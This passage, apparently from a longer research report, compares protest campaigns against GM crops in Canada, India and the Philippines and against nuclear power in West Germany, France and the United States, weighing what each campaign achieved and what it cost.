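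In *Growing Resistance*, Eaton (2013) asks why farmers who had accepted other GM crops fought GM wheat. Part of the answer is that canola was a fairly recent Canadian invention with strong backing from private industry, while wheat had a long history on the prairies and a place in religion and national identity. Eaton also stresses farmers' resistance to corporate control, which gives the injustice frame more weight than the export argument alone would suggest. Winston (2013), in *Grappling with Grain*, argues that the dispute revealed conflicting interests among farmers, agribusiness and consumers.

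Canadian regulators assessed new crops for safety and could not refuse one over lost sales. The coalition therefore had to persuade Monsanto itself. In May 2004 the company announced that it was deferring the wheat, citing the shrinking area of spring wheat and better prospects elsewhere in its business. These were probably real considerations, but the Wheat Board had also made clear that Monsanto's prospective customers did not want the product. *Growing Resistance* (Chopra, 2014), a review written from within a campaign network, counts GM wheat among only a handful of GM crops that failed to reach the Canadian market.

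The export argument got a small test in 2018, when officials found a few unauthorised GM wheat plants in a ditch in Alberta. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency (2018) said there was no evidence that the wheat had entered the food or feed supply. Japan and South Korea temporarily suspended imports of Canadian wheat anyway. That November, delegates of a Manitoba farm group that had belonged to the old coalition voted to lobby for a ban on importing, testing or introducing glyphosate-tolerant wheat, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Why some Canadian farmers don't want glyphosate-tolerant GMO wheat*. (Glyphosate is the active ingredient of Roundup.)

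### Cotton and aubergine in India

By the late 1990s, insects were destroying much of India's cotton crop, heavy spraying no longer controlled them reliably, and many cotton farmers were in debt. Monsanto and an Indian partner were testing Bt cotton, which carries a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and makes a protein that kills bollworms, the worst of the pests.

In 1998 a farmers' union in the Indian state of Karnataka led "Operation Cremate Monsanto", in which activists burned trial plots of genetically modified cotton. Many wrongly believed that the cotton contained Terminator genes, and this rumour helped the campaign portray Monsanto as a foreign threat to Indian farmers, as the political scientist Ronald Herring explains in an article for the University of Pennsylvania's Center for the Advanced Study of India.

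Indian farmers were growing GM cotton before the government had approved any. In 2001 officials discovered that growers in Gujarat had planted thousands of hectares with Navbharat-151, an unapproved variety containing the Bt gene. They ordered the crop destroyed, but the farmers resisted, and seed with the same gene went on circulating. Even *Bt cotton is failing blame the farmers*, a GMWatch article by an opponent of GM crops, says these unapproved seeds were better than the approved ones. The government first approved Bt cotton in March 2002, and within ten years it made up about 90 per cent of India's cotton planting.

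Herring says that the campaign failed because farmers recognised their own interests, and that activists did not listen to them. The illegal trade supports his view, because it is hard to describe farmers as victims of a seed they took risks to obtain. The trade also weakened the charge of monopoly, at least in the early years, because farmers who grew unlicensed seed paid Monsanto nothing.

The complaint about monopoly was more effective as a demand for lower prices. In 2006 pressure from the state of Andhra Pradesh cut the price of Bt cotton seed by more than half, and the national government later imposed its own price controls. A campaign text on the website Transcend accuses Monsanto of fighting both the controls and an inquiry by India's competition authority. Cotton growers wanted cheaper seed, and they could support that demand without giving up the crop.

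Campaigners also blamed GM seed for suicides among indebted farmers. The activist Vandana Shiva's slogan was "No GMO seeds, no debt, no suicides", according to GMWatch's *Indian cotton farmers defy Monsanto with native seeds* (2019). But Herring traces the talk of "suicide seeds" to 1998, four years before anyone could legally sell Bt cotton. Official records also show roughly 16,000 to 18,000 farmer suicides a year between 1998 and 2010, with no lasting rise as Bt cotton spread from almost none of the crop to most of it.

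However, national totals can hide local harm, and police records of suicide aren't very reliable. Indian companies sold Bt cotton as hybrids, which farmers have to buy again each year. According to a paper quoted in GMWatch's *Planting non-GM cotton could double yields, say scientists*, the cost of this seed led farmers to plant too sparsely, which kept yields low and drove many into debt and some to suicide. This is an objection to how the seed was sold, since the Bt gene could also have gone into cheaper varieties that farmers could replant.

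The benefits of Bt cotton are disputed too. Glenn Davis Stone, an anthropologist, and K. R. Kranthi, a former director of India's Central Institute for Cotton Research, studied the long-term record. According to WashU's *Long-term analysis shows GM cotton no match for insects in India*, they found that cotton yields jumped in 2003, when Bt varieties made up less than 5 per cent of the crop, and that fertiliser and insecticide may explain more of the gain than Bt seed does. Farmers now spend more on seed, fertiliser and insecticide. The evidence does not show that Bt cotton caused a national wave of suicides, or that every farmer who bought the seed ended up better off.

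India's biotechnology regulator cleared Bt aubergine in October 2009, but the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, decided to consult the public before allowing farmers to grow it. He held seven hearings around the country in early 2010, which drew about 8,000 people. State governments, including some in the main aubergine-growing regions, objected or asked him to wait. Agriculture is largely a state responsibility in India, so he could hardly ignore them. In February he declared a moratorium until independent studies had satisfied both the public and scientists that the crop was safe.

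The Genetic Literacy Project's *Rollout of Vitamin A enhanced GMO Golden Rice in the Philippines blocked* (2024) says that India acted because field trials had revealed serious health concerns, but Ramesh's stated reasons were mainly the lack of scientific consensus, the states' opposition and the shortage of independent testing. The article also notes that by 2024 India had still not allowed farmers to grow any GM food crop.

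The two crops had the same kind of gene and some of the same opponents. But people eat aubergine, so consumers had a direct stake in it. A minister also stopped the crop before many farmers had tried it and had something to defend. Thousands of farmers in Bangladesh took up Bt aubergine after the country approved it in 2013, so the minister's decision doesn't show that farmers had no use for the crop.

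### Golden Rice in the Philippine courts

Golden Rice contains added genes that make its grains produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Public institutes developed it for people who eat little besides rice. TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears* cites World Health Organization figures that vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within twelve months.

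Campaigners could not easily make the usual complaint about corporate greed, because the Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice) and the International Rice Research Institute had developed this rice. They concentrated instead on how the government had made its decisions. Ong (2024), the justice who wrote the 2024 judgment, recounts that groups had objected since 2017 to a lack of consultation, openness and independent risk assessment. They also cited an Indian study that found the rice contained little beta-carotene and lost it quickly in storage. Regulators nevertheless allowed a field trial in 2019 and commercial growing in 2021.

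In October 2022 six organisations and eight individuals petitioned the Supreme Court for a writ of kalikasan, a remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment, against Golden Rice and an insect-resistant Bt aubergine from the University of the Philippines. MASIPAG, a network of farmers, scientists and non-governmental organisations, led the petitioners, who included Greenpeace Southeast Asia, the peasant movement KMP and Salinlahi, an alliance for children's concerns.

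MASIPAG and Greenpeace had used this remedy before. In 2013 they won a case against field trials of Bt aubergine, and they won again on appeal in 2015. The Supreme Court reversed its ruling in 2016 because the trials were already over and the government had replaced the rules. This time they sued over permits that were still in force. The Supreme Court issued the writ in April 2023 and sent the case to the Court of Appeals, which revoked the permits on 17 April 2024.

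The court said that scientists disagreed about the crops and that the uncertainty created potentially grave threats to people and the environment. It stopped commercial growing until the agencies prove that the crops are safe and meet all legal requirements. The halt is formally conditional, but few technologies could ever meet the standard of "full scientific certainty" given in Inquirer's *CA stops commercial growing of GMO crops*. MASIPAG framed the result in terms of justice. Its statement in The Philippine Star's *Victory for farmers, people, and planet!!!* (2024) celebrated farmers who had asserted their constitutional rights.

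At first, the judgment also barred new applications for any GM crop, including imports. The petitioners asked the court to modify this part because the country imports GM maize and soya for animal feed. Inquirer's *CA* reports that the court removed it in August 2024. The European supermarkets' pledges had also made an exception for animal feed.

Critics say that opposition to Golden Rice has killed children. Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* (2026) publicised researcher Abi Olvera's calculation that delay in 11 countries had caused about 106,000 deaths and left another 210,000 to 425,000 children blind. In 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates called on Greenpeace to end its campaign and suggested that it amounted to a crime against humanity. *Scientists hit CA ruling vs Bt eggplant, GMO* (Ronda, 2024) reports that leading Filipino scientists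 called the 2024 judgment a regrettable loss for the country.

If Golden Rice works as intended, keeping it from malnourished children seriously harms them. Estimates of how much harm the delay did are much less certain, because they depend on how many farmers would have planted the rice, how much of it children would have eaten and how long the beta-carotene would have lasted. Reason also blames campaigners for the whole delay, but breeders spent years developing versions with enough beta-carotene and acceptable yields, and PhilRice applied for trials of the present version only in 2017. Supporters can reply that hostile campaigns made regulators slower and more demanding. Nobody can reliably divide the delay between these causes, which also makes it uncertain whether the campaign can be credited with a victory.

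PhilRice has asked the Supreme Court to overturn the judgment. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (December 2025) reported that the court was still reviewing the case and that the halt remained in force. No later ruling appears to have changed this.

Regulators have meanwhile approved another GM rice, with extra iron and zinc, as ISAAA's *Philippines Approves Commercial Propagation of High Iron and Zinc Rice* (2026) announced in May. MASIPAG wants that permit suspended too. A spokesman warned that company-owned seed could trap small farmers in debt, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*, although this rice is owned by PhilRice, a public institute. At the end of September 2026, ISAAA and CropLife Philippines, an industry association, held a two-day seminar on crop biotechnology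 for members of the judiciary, including representatives of both courts in the Golden Rice case (ISAAA, *The Future of Food and Law II*, 2026).

### When the supposed victims want the technology

The campaigns against sterile seed and Bt cotton suggest that an injustice frame fails when its supposed victims want the technology. Farmers had no reason to want sterile seed, so nobody was likely to contradict RAFI on their behalf. Indian cotton growers wanted Bt cotton and kept planting it, which contradicted the campaign's claim that they were its victims.

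But farmers' wishes decided the outcome only where farmers could act on them. An Indian cotton grower could buy illegal seed from a neighbour, and the Wheat Board's directors answered to the farmers who would have grown GM wheat. In the Philippines the decision belonged to a court, which did not have to consider how many farmers wanted the crops. Filipino farmers plant GM maize on about 85 per cent of the country's maize land, according to the Inquirer's *Legal obstacles hamper adoption of genetically modified crops*, so they are not hostile to GM seed in general. Many aubergine growers might have welcomed a plant that resists its worst pest. The campaign still won, using a legal argument about uncertainty and with support from some farmers' organisations.

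It is also often unclear who the victims are. Golden Rice offers farmers no better yield, and the people it is meant to help are mostly small children, who can't plant it or go to court. Salinlahi claimed to speak for children in the lawsuit against the rice, and the Nobel laureates who supported the rice claimed to defend them. A farmers' union can speak for its members with more authority, but the one that led Operation Cremate Monsanto still misjudged what most cotton growers would do.

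Farmers' experience with similar seed also matters. AP's *Malaysian farmers, environmental groups call for rejection of GMO rice trial* (2026) reports that a coalition of 61 Malaysian organisations asked regulators in August 2026 to reject a small trial of GM rice. Abdul Rashid Yob, a coalition spokesman who leads a farmers' association with 200,000 members, said that an earlier herbicide-tolerant rice had raised production at first, until the weeds became resistant and farmers had to pay for more herbicide. The coalition also complained that Malaysian law would not adequately compensate farmers whose crops the GM rice contaminated. Regulators say that the trial would take place in a closed net house far from any farmland. They had not announced a decision when AP reported.

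## Nuclear power in West Germany and France

Farmers also began the campaign that made nuclear power a national dispute in West Germany. They were winegrowers on the Kaiserstuhl, a group of hills beside the Rhine near the French border, where the regional electricity company planned a large nuclear plant. By early 1975, West German companies had started building 16 large reactors with little opposition. Germany closed its last reactor in April 2023. France had similar protests in the same years, but it built one of the world's largest reactor fleets and still runs nearly all of it.

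### Fog over the vineyards

The company first chose the town of Breisach. In 1972 winegrowers learned that the plant's cooling towers would give off enormous amounts of water vapour. They feared it would hang over the slopes as fog, block the sun and leave their grapes with too little sugar for anything better than table wine. Engels (2003) explains in *Geschichte und Heimat* that many of them had just spent heavily, with the state government's help, on reshaping their vineyards for machinery.

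An electrician and a winegrower went from village to village with meteorological reports. Milder's *Lokaler Protest im Oberrheintal* reports that 889 of the 891 voters in the electrician's home village signed a petition against the planned nuclear plant at Breisach. More than 60,000 people signed across the region. With an election coming, the state government shelved the plan.

In July 1973 a radio broadcast announced that the plant would be built in Wyhl, a village of 2,700 people further down the Rhine. Wyhl's mayor had lobbied for it, hoping for jobs and enough tax revenue to build an indoor swimming pool. In January 1975 about 55 per cent of the village's voters agreed to sell the land. The neighbouring villages, which would have got the fog but not the tax revenue, were against the plant, and some of their councils later went to court to stop it.

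The winegrowers' complaint was narrow at first, and Milder accepts that a better plant, or one further from the vineyards, might have satisfied many of them. Officials then gave them other reasons to object. In 1972 the state's official gazette suggested that the Rhine plain would soon have no room for housing or recreation, which would have to move to the foothills. Older villagers had watched from those foothills in 1945 as Allied artillery destroyed their homes. At a licensing hearing in July 1974, the presiding official skipped whole topics and gave many people no chance to speak. Opponents walked out and came back with a black coffin labelled "Democracy".

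Milder (2016) argues in *From Wyhl to Wall Street* that this link between vineyards and democracy made the movement grow. In Gamson's terms, the fog was a risk, the officials' dismissal of it was the injustice, and the officials were the adversary. Engels adds a third element, *Heimat*, the German word for a home region and people's attachment to it. Protesters wrote songs and slogans in the local Alemannic dialect, which people also speak in Alsace and northern Switzerland. One speaker told a rally that Wyhl had become for them what the flag in battle was to their ancestors.

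As the opponents' reasons broadened, so did their demand. Their best-known slogan called for no nuclear plant in Wyhl "or anywhere else", which is explicit opposition to nuclear power. It also countered the charge that the winegrowers only wanted the plant's fog to affect someone else.

The local groups had useful allies. Academics in Freiburg had organised against the plant since 1971 and could challenge the government's experts. Alsatians were fighting a reactor at Fessenheim and a lead works at Marckolsheim, both just across the river. Twenty-one citizens' groups from both banks formed a joint committee in August 1974 that renounced violence and stayed neutral between political parties. The groups announced that they would occupy the sites at Wyhl and Marckolsheim if building began.

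Milder writes that two other partners, the Freiburg communists and the Young European Federalists, saw the protest as a way to pursue their own agendas and had not suddenly discovered ecology. The communists had dismissed it in 1972 as a fight by "doctors and big vintners" for their own profits, but by 1975 they were praising it as a struggle of the masses. The federalists liked seeing French and German people cooperate.

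### Nine months in the forest

The protest against the lead works at Marckolsheim served as a rehearsal for Wyhl. Protesters occupied the Marckolsheim site in September 1974, and the French government banned the factory the following February. A week before the ban, on 18 February 1975, some 300 people walked onto the Wyhl site and stopped the machines. Most were middle-aged farmers and winegrowers. According to Rohrmoser's *Performative Formen des Protests*, organisers had asked everyone to dress decently so as not to provoke the other side.

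Two days later police cleared the site with water cannon and arrested 54 people. The following Sunday about 30,000 people gathered nearby, and around 2,000 of them took the site back and kept it until November. The occupiers built a round wooden hall for 600 people and held evening classes on nuclear physics, travel and local folklore, which drew 30 to 400 listeners.

The state premier, Hans Filbinger, said that without the plant the lights would start going out by the end of the decade. He blamed outside extremists and linked them to the terrorists who had just kidnapped a Berlin politician. His timing was poor, because national television soon showed police beating and hosing people who were plainly local and often elderly. The local chairman of Filbinger's own party, the Christian Democrats (CDU), resigned his post and joined the opponents.

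In January 1976 the citizens' groups agreed to keep to legal methods, and in return the government and the company dropped all charges and claims for damages and agreed to commission new expert reports. In March 1977 a court in Freiburg ruled that the company could not build the plant without a burst shield, a structure to contain the reactor vessel if it ruptured. A higher court reversed this five years later. Another 30,000 people demonstrated, and at the end of 1983 Filbinger's successor, Lothar Späth, said there was no longer any hurry. The government formally dropped the plan in 1994.

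The opponents therefore lost in court but still stopped the reactor. Späth's stated reasons were that electricity use was growing slowly and that the state could import power from France. Neither reason would have applied if the reactor had already been built, as it probably would have been without the occupation. Protest and the first judgment delayed the project for about eight years, during which the forecasts behind it turned out to be wrong. The opponents were also lucky. Rohrmoser reports that a second police clearance failed only because a senior officer refused to carry out the order, a fact that did not become public for 25 years.

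### Brokdorf, Gorleben and the unions

People came from all over Western Europe to see the camp at Wyhl, and many went home meaning to copy it, but they mostly failed. As Milder wrote for the Environment & Society Portal, they had not spent years building alliances beforehand, and the police had also learned from Wyhl. At Brokdorf, on the lower Elbe, attempts to occupy the site in 1976 and 1977 ended in pitched battles. Courts then halted construction for several years. When it resumed in 1981, around 100,000 people defied a ban to demonstrate. In *Die Anti-AKW Bewegung in Norddeutschland*, Milz (2025) calls this a great revolt. The plant still opened in 1986.

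Schaab notes in *Warum Wyhl?* that campaigners in these years talked less about farming and more about radiation, nuclear waste and the use of plutonium in weapons. The writer Robert Jungk argued in *Der Atomstaat* (1977) that a country with a nuclear industry would have to become a police state to guard it. His argument suited the radical left, and police conduct at the sites made it more believable, but Schaab thinks it also encouraged militancy on both sides. Most of the protesters were now young and educated, and fewer were country people.

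Gorleben, in a thinly populated corner of Lower Saxony, was the exception. In 1977 the state's Christian Democratic premier, Ernst Albrecht, chose it for a plant to reprocess spent fuel and an underground store for the waste. Local farmers and landowners joined the opposition. In March 1979, three days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, they drove their tractors into Hanover, the state capital, where about 100,000 people met them. That May, Albrecht said that the reprocessing plant was technically feasible but that he could not carry it through politically.

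Albrecht kept the plan for the waste store. Exploration of the salt dome continued on and off for decades, and from the 1990s thousands of police escorted each shipment of waste to a temporary storage hall nearby. In 2020 the federal company looking for a permanent site ruled out Gorleben on geological grounds. A later reprocessing project, at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, also drew huge protests, but Schaab attributes its end in 1989 to a cheaper offer from France.

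The trade unions supported nuclear power for most of this period, so the anti-nuclear movement won most of its early victories without their help and despite opposition from much of organised labour. Union leaders thought full employment depended on cheap electricity, and their members built the reactors and worked in them. In November 1977 unions and works councils filled a football stadium in Dortmund with some 40,000 people calling for more power stations, including nuclear ones. A minority of union members organised against nuclear power but had little effect on their leaders. The main union federation did not call for a phase-out until May 1986, a month after the explosion at Chernobyl.

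### Into parliament and out of nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power were among the founders of the Greens, who became a national party in 1980 and entered the federal parliament in 1983. Their votes came largely from people who might otherwise have supported the Social Democrats (SPD), which had governed during most of the reactor programme. Even so, *Der Atomausstieg*, a legal study of the phase-out, quotes a judgement from the early 1980s that nobody could expect a complete exit from nuclear power in the foreseeable future.

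Chernobyl changed the SPD's position, and in August 1986 the party resolved to give up nuclear power within ten years. It was then in opposition and could not act on this until 1998, when it formed a government with the Greens. The coalition negotiated with the electricity companies instead of ordering them to close their reactors. The resulting law of 2002 banned new reactors and gave each existing one a quota of electricity it could produce before it had to shut, which worked out at an operating life of about 32 years. No company had started building a reactor since 1982, so the ban cost them little at the time.

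Many activists thought the deal was far too slow, and it also proved easy to undo. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats extended the reactors' lives by 8 or 14 years, depending on their age, which revived the protests. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) puts the extra profit for the companies at around €73 billion.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. The next day some 60,000 people formed a chain from Stuttgart to the reactors at Neckarwestheim. They had planned it weeks earlier as a protest against the extension. Within days Merkel suspended her new law and took the oldest reactors off the grid. On 27 March the CDU lost power after 58 years in Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Wyhl, and the Greens' Winfried Kretschmann became premier. At the end of June the federal parliament voted by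 513 to 79 to close eight reactors for good and the other nine by the end of 2022.

No other large European country reacted to Fukushima in this way, so the accident cannot explain the decision by itself. Germany already had an organised anti-nuclear movement, a party that could take votes from the government and an older phase-out law that Merkel could more or less restore. Harrison guesses that protest raised the probability of the phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points. He spent only a few hours on each of his cases and has taken part in AI protests himself, so the figure is a rough opinion. It also depends on what counts as protest. The estimate seems reasonable or even high for the crowds of 2011 alone, but it is hard to imagine the phase-out without the four decades of campaigning that produced the Greens.

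After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and gas prices soared, the German government kept the last three reactors running for a few extra months. They closed on 15 April 2023, which achieved the anti-nuclear movement's goal, but by then most of the public no longer supported it. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that week, 59 per cent of Germans called the closure wrong and 34 per cent called it right.

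### Creys-Malville and Plogoff

Protests against nuclear power began earlier in France than in West Germany, and German protesters learned from them. About a thousand people marched at Fessenheim in April 1971. But in March 1974, a few months after oil prices had soared, Pierre Messmer's government announced a large programme of reactors without first holding a vote in parliament. The state owned Électricité de France (EDF), the only major electricity company. EDF could borrow cheaply and order many reactors of the same design.

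On 31 July 1977 about 60,000 people, many of them from Germany and Switzerland, marched on Creys-Malville, east of Lyon. EDF and its partners were building a fast breeder reactor there, Superphénix, which was designed to make more plutonium than it used. The prefect, the state's local representative, had banned the demonstration and publicly blamed German troublemakers. Police fired grenades at the crowd, killing Vital Michalon, a young physics teacher, and maiming several other people.

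Police violence had brought the movement new supporters at Wyhl, but at Creys-Malville it seems to have frightened many away, and the French movement never again gathered so many people for an attempt on a building site. The violence was much worse than at Wyhl, and the pictures were less one-sided because some demonstrators had come ready to fight. Construction of the Superphénix reactor continued. The reactor started up in the mid-1980s, worked badly, and closed after the French Greens joined a Socialist-led government in 1997.

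The French campaign at Plogoff, on the western tip of Brittany, looked much more like Wyhl. Fishermen, farmers and their families defended their coast against a planned reactor. In early 1980 the mayors refused to hold the legally required public inquiry, so the authorities brought the documents in vans guarded by riot police. Residents fought the police nearly every day for six weeks, but the authorities finished the inquiry and approved the plant.

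François Mitterrand, the Socialist candidate in the 1981 presidential election, promised to cancel the Plogoff project and did so after winning. His party had also suggested it would freeze the wider nuclear programme and hold a national debate, but once in office it trimmed the programme slightly and carried on. By 1990 reactors produced about three-quarters of France's electricity.

The Socialists had few reasons to do more. The CGT, the largest union among EDF's workers, strongly supported nuclear power, as did the Communist Party, which joined the new government. The CFDT, a rival union federation, criticised the scale of the programme and supplied the movement with some of its best technical arguments. This gave French campaigners a union ally that the Germans lacked, but it was not enough. French Greens won no seats in the National Assembly until 1997, largely because the voting system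 penalised small parties, whereas a party in West Germany needed only 5 per cent of the vote to enter parliament.

### How open the state is, and how strong

Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* tries to explain such differences through features of the state rather than the movement. It compares how open each state is to demands from outside the established parties and interest groups, and how well it can carry out the policies it adopts. Openness depends on factors such as the number of parties and the independence of the legislature. The capacity to carry out policy depends on how centralised the state is, how far it controls the relevant industry, and whether courts can obstruct it.

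| | Carries out its policies well | Carries out its policies poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Open to new demands | Sweden | United States |
| Largely closed | France | West Germany |

Kitschelt argued that movements in open states lobby, litigate and stand for election because these methods work there, while movements in closed states turn to confrontation. The state's capacity affects what they achieve. A strong, open state such as Sweden can change its policy and carry out the change. A strong, closed state can ignore its opponents and build, as France did. In West Germany, opponents could not get the government to change its policy, but the government could not reliably get its reactors built, which led to years of stalemate. Kitschelt also expected movements in closed states to put pressure on the political system itself, and the rise of the Greens fits this well.

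Kitschelt's scheme explains why Plogoff remained an isolated success, but West Germany fits it less well. The winegrowers won their first judgment in a regional court and faced a state government that worried about elections, which makes the country look fairly open. Kitschelt treats independent courts mainly as an obstacle to carrying out policy, but they also give outsiders a way to influence it, so the two dimensions are harder to separate than they appear in the table.

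Other scholars object that the scheme is too static. French institutions hardly changed between 1980 and 1982, but the anti-nuclear movement's prospects changed completely because the Socialists no longer needed its votes. Kriesi and others therefore added party alignments and the state's usual treatment of protesters to the scheme. Another criticism is that campaigners, rather than institutions, have to persuade people that a reactor is a problem. This is easier after a few visible victories, so public opinion is partly a result of the opportunities it is supposed to explain.

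Kolb tested a wider set of causes in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, which covers 18 industrial democracies up to the Chernobyl accident. He found that institutions, public opinion, conflict among elites and the viability of the movement's goal all mattered, and that different opportunities mattered for different goals. This seems right for West Germany and France. Cancelling one reactor required persistent local opposition and a nervous politician, and France had both at Plogoff. Ending a national programme required a party that could get into government and stay there. In Germany, a long pause in new reactor orders also helped.

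### What the phase-out cost

Campaigners won in Germany, and there is a serious case that the country is worse off for it. In the most careful estimate, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data on power stations to work out what would have happened if the reactors closed after Fukushima had kept running. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In the first version of their paper, in 2019, they estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly from some 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. In the published version, in 2022, they estimated it at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, with deaths again the largest part.

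They concluded that the benefits of closing the reactors, a lower risk of accidents and less waste, could outweigh the costs only if policymakers greatly overestimated the danger. Taxpayers bore a separate, smaller expense when the electricity companies sued over the 2011 reversal and the government agreed in 2021 to pay them about €2.4 billion.

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, thinks restrictions on nuclear power have caused some countries tens of billions of dollars in losses and thousands of deaths a year. He also thinks the restrictions kept the industry from learning to build more cheaply, so opponents could later say, correctly, that reactors were expensive. He gives no separate figure for Germany and warns that his writing sounds more confident than he is.

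Defenders of the phase-out reply to the economists that German coal power fell steeply in 2023, the year the last reactors closed, but it would presumably have fallen further with the reactors still running. The coalition that negotiated the phase-out also passed the law that subsidised wind and solar power on a large scale. Its supporters make a better argument, that neither companies nor voters would have accepted so much renewable energy if the reactors had stayed. If they are right, Germany could not have had both all its reactors and all its wind farms, though nobody can test this directly. People also disagree about how to count a very unlikely accident that could make a region uninhabitable, and this disagreement cannot be settled with averages.

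Even on a generous reading of these replies, Germany did harm in the years just after 2011 by closing reactors while its coal plants kept running.

### Countries that changed their minds

Several European countries have since reversed their phase-outs. Sweden's parliament decided after a referendum in 1980 to close every reactor by 2010. The country closed two, and in 2010 parliament voted narrowly to let companies replace the others. The Netherlands had planned to shut its only commercial reactor, at Borssele, by 2004. It later allowed the plant to run until 2033 and now wants to build more reactors. Belgium passed a phase-out law in 2003, with Greens in the government, and repealed it in May 2025. The repeal came too late for most of its reactors, and by the end of that year only two of the original seven were still running.

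Italy closed its nuclear plants after a referendum that followed Chernobyl, and its voters rejected a return to nuclear power three months after Fukushima. In 2025 its government approved a draft law to bring nuclear power back. Swiss voters accepted a ban on new plants in 2017, but their government proposed lifting it in August 2025. France had never planned a full exit, but in 2015 it passed a law to cut the nuclear share of its electricity to half. It closed the Fessenheim plant in 2020, partly because of German pressure, then abandoned the target in 2023 and is planning new reactors.

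These reversals only partly fit Yandle's account of why restrictions last. Wind and solar firms gained from the phase-outs and had reason to defend them, but high gas prices after 2022 and concern about the climate gave governments stronger reasons to change course. Restarting a closed reactor is harder than reversing a change in the law. American companies are trying to restart a few reactors that they had shut but not dismantled. German owners have been dismantling theirs, and in October 2025 demolition crews blew up the two cooling towers at Gundremmingen in Bavaria.

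## Nuclear power in the United States

In the early 1970s American officials talked of 1,000 reactors by the end of the century, but the country never had many more than 110 running at once. Dozens of utilities ordered reactors, each with its own customers and often its own design, whereas in France one state company did nearly all the building. A federal agency, from 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), judged whether a plant was safe, while the states decided whether a utility needed a new power station and how much it could charge for electricity. This is roughly what Kitschelt meant when he classed the United States as open to new demands and poor at carrying out its policies.

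Opponents could intervene at many points. In New Hampshire they occupied a building site, in California they changed state law, and on Long Island the county government refused to cooperate with a nearly finished plant.

### Seabrook

The Public Service Company of New Hampshire planned two reactors at Seabrook, a small town beside a salt marsh. In March 1976 residents voted narrowly against the plant, but the vote had no legal force. That July activists founded the Clamshell Alliance, named after the clams they expected the plant's warm waste water to harm. Some of them knew about the occupation at Wyhl and hoped to do the same at Seabrook.

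Police arrested 18 people at the Seabrook site on 1 August 1976 and about 180 three weeks later. The second group had planted small trees and sung songs for 75 minutes, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Clamshell Alliance campaigns against Seabrook Nuclear Power Plant, New Hampshire, 1976-1989*. On 30 April 1977 more than 2,000 people walked onto the site, and police arrested 1,414 of them. Many refused to pay bail. The state held them in National Guard armouries for up to two weeks, then released them because detaining them was costing it tens of thousands of dollars, according to Poster House's *Seabrook Occupation & Restoration*.

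The organisers gave their plans to the police, the National Guard and the company beforehand, according to the Clamshell Alliance's *Seabrook* (2024). The Harvard Crimson reported at the time that farmers, schoolteachers, doctors, housewives and blue-collar workers supported the alliance. Participants writing in Science for the People's *Fighting Nukes at Seabrook* thought nobody could misinterpret people sitting on a building site to stop construction, and that the response to the protest had exposed an alliance of government and industry against public participation. The campaign combined explicit opposition with an injustice frame, as at Wyhl after the first two years.

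The alliance planned a bigger occupation for June 1978. The state's attorney general offered its members a legal rally on the site instead, provided they left afterwards. The coordinating committee accepted without the consensus that the alliance's rules required. Around 20,000 people came, the campaign's largest crowd, but members who had wanted an occupation felt betrayed and the alliance split. In October 1979 the more militant faction tried to break through the fences, and police drove them back with clubs and tear gas. NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance* says construction went on for most of the next decade without mass protest.

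The company's worst trouble came from its customers, whom it had begun charging for the unfinished reactors. In November 1978 Hugh Gallen, a Democrat who campaigned against the charge, unseated Meldrim Thomson, the governor who had ordered the mass arrests. The legislature banned the charge the next year, so the company had to borrow more. It gave up the second reactor in 1984 and went bankrupt in January 1988. The Clamshell Alliance had fought the rate increases too, but most of Gallen's voters presumably wanted cheaper electricity and had no intention of occupying the reactor site.

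Opponents could still try to block Seabrook over evacuation planning. The plant is a few miles from the Massachusetts border, and Governor Michael Dukakis refused to submit an emergency plan for the towns on his side. Federal regulators then changed their rules so that a company could submit its own plan. Dukakis lost the 1988 presidential election to George H. W. Bush, and in 1990 the NRC licensed Seabrook's first reactor, which is still running.

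### How California's law survived

In June 1976 Californians voted about two to one against Proposition 15, an initiative that would have restricted existing reactors as well as new ones. Days before the vote the legislature had passed milder laws, partly to give worried voters an alternative. One of them barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. No such method existed, so in practice the law was a moratorium.

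Two utilities sued, arguing that the federal Atomic Energy Act left no room for such a law, and a district court agreed. An appeals court reversed, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983).

The ruling depended on a division of authority that Congress had kept since 1954. The federal government regulates radiation safety, while the states decide economic questions, such as whether they need more generating capacity and what kind of plant should provide it. If a state banned reactors because it thought them dangerous, it would be intruding on federal authority and the ban would be invalid. The justices therefore had to decide whether California had passed its law for safety or economic reasons.

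California defended its law on economic grounds. Utilities store spent fuel in pools at the reactor site. Without a permanent store, the pools fill up, and a utility may have to shut down a reactor that its customers are still paying for, or buy storage at an unpredictable price. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this "avowed economic" purpose without looking for a hidden one, though many of the law's supporters were surely afraid of radiation. It also found no conflict with NRC licensing, which allows utilities to build reactors but doesn't require them to. Two justices wrote separately that they would have let a state ban new reactors even for safety reasons.

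So the same prohibition could be upheld or struck down depending on the reasons a state gave for it. Vermont's legislature later gave itself the power to stop the Vermont Yankee plant from continuing to run, and the owner sued. The judge read transcripts of committee hearings in which legislators worried about radiation and discussed finding another word for safety. He struck down the central provisions in 2012, and an appeals court largely agreed the following year. The owner closed the plant in 2014 anyway because it was losing money. Recent federal attempts to override state AI laws raise a similar question about what is left to the states.

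California's law applied only to new plants, so opponents of Diablo Canyon, which was already under construction, had to use other methods. In September 1981 a blockade there led to about 1,900 arrests, more than at Seabrook. Both reactors were operating by 1986.

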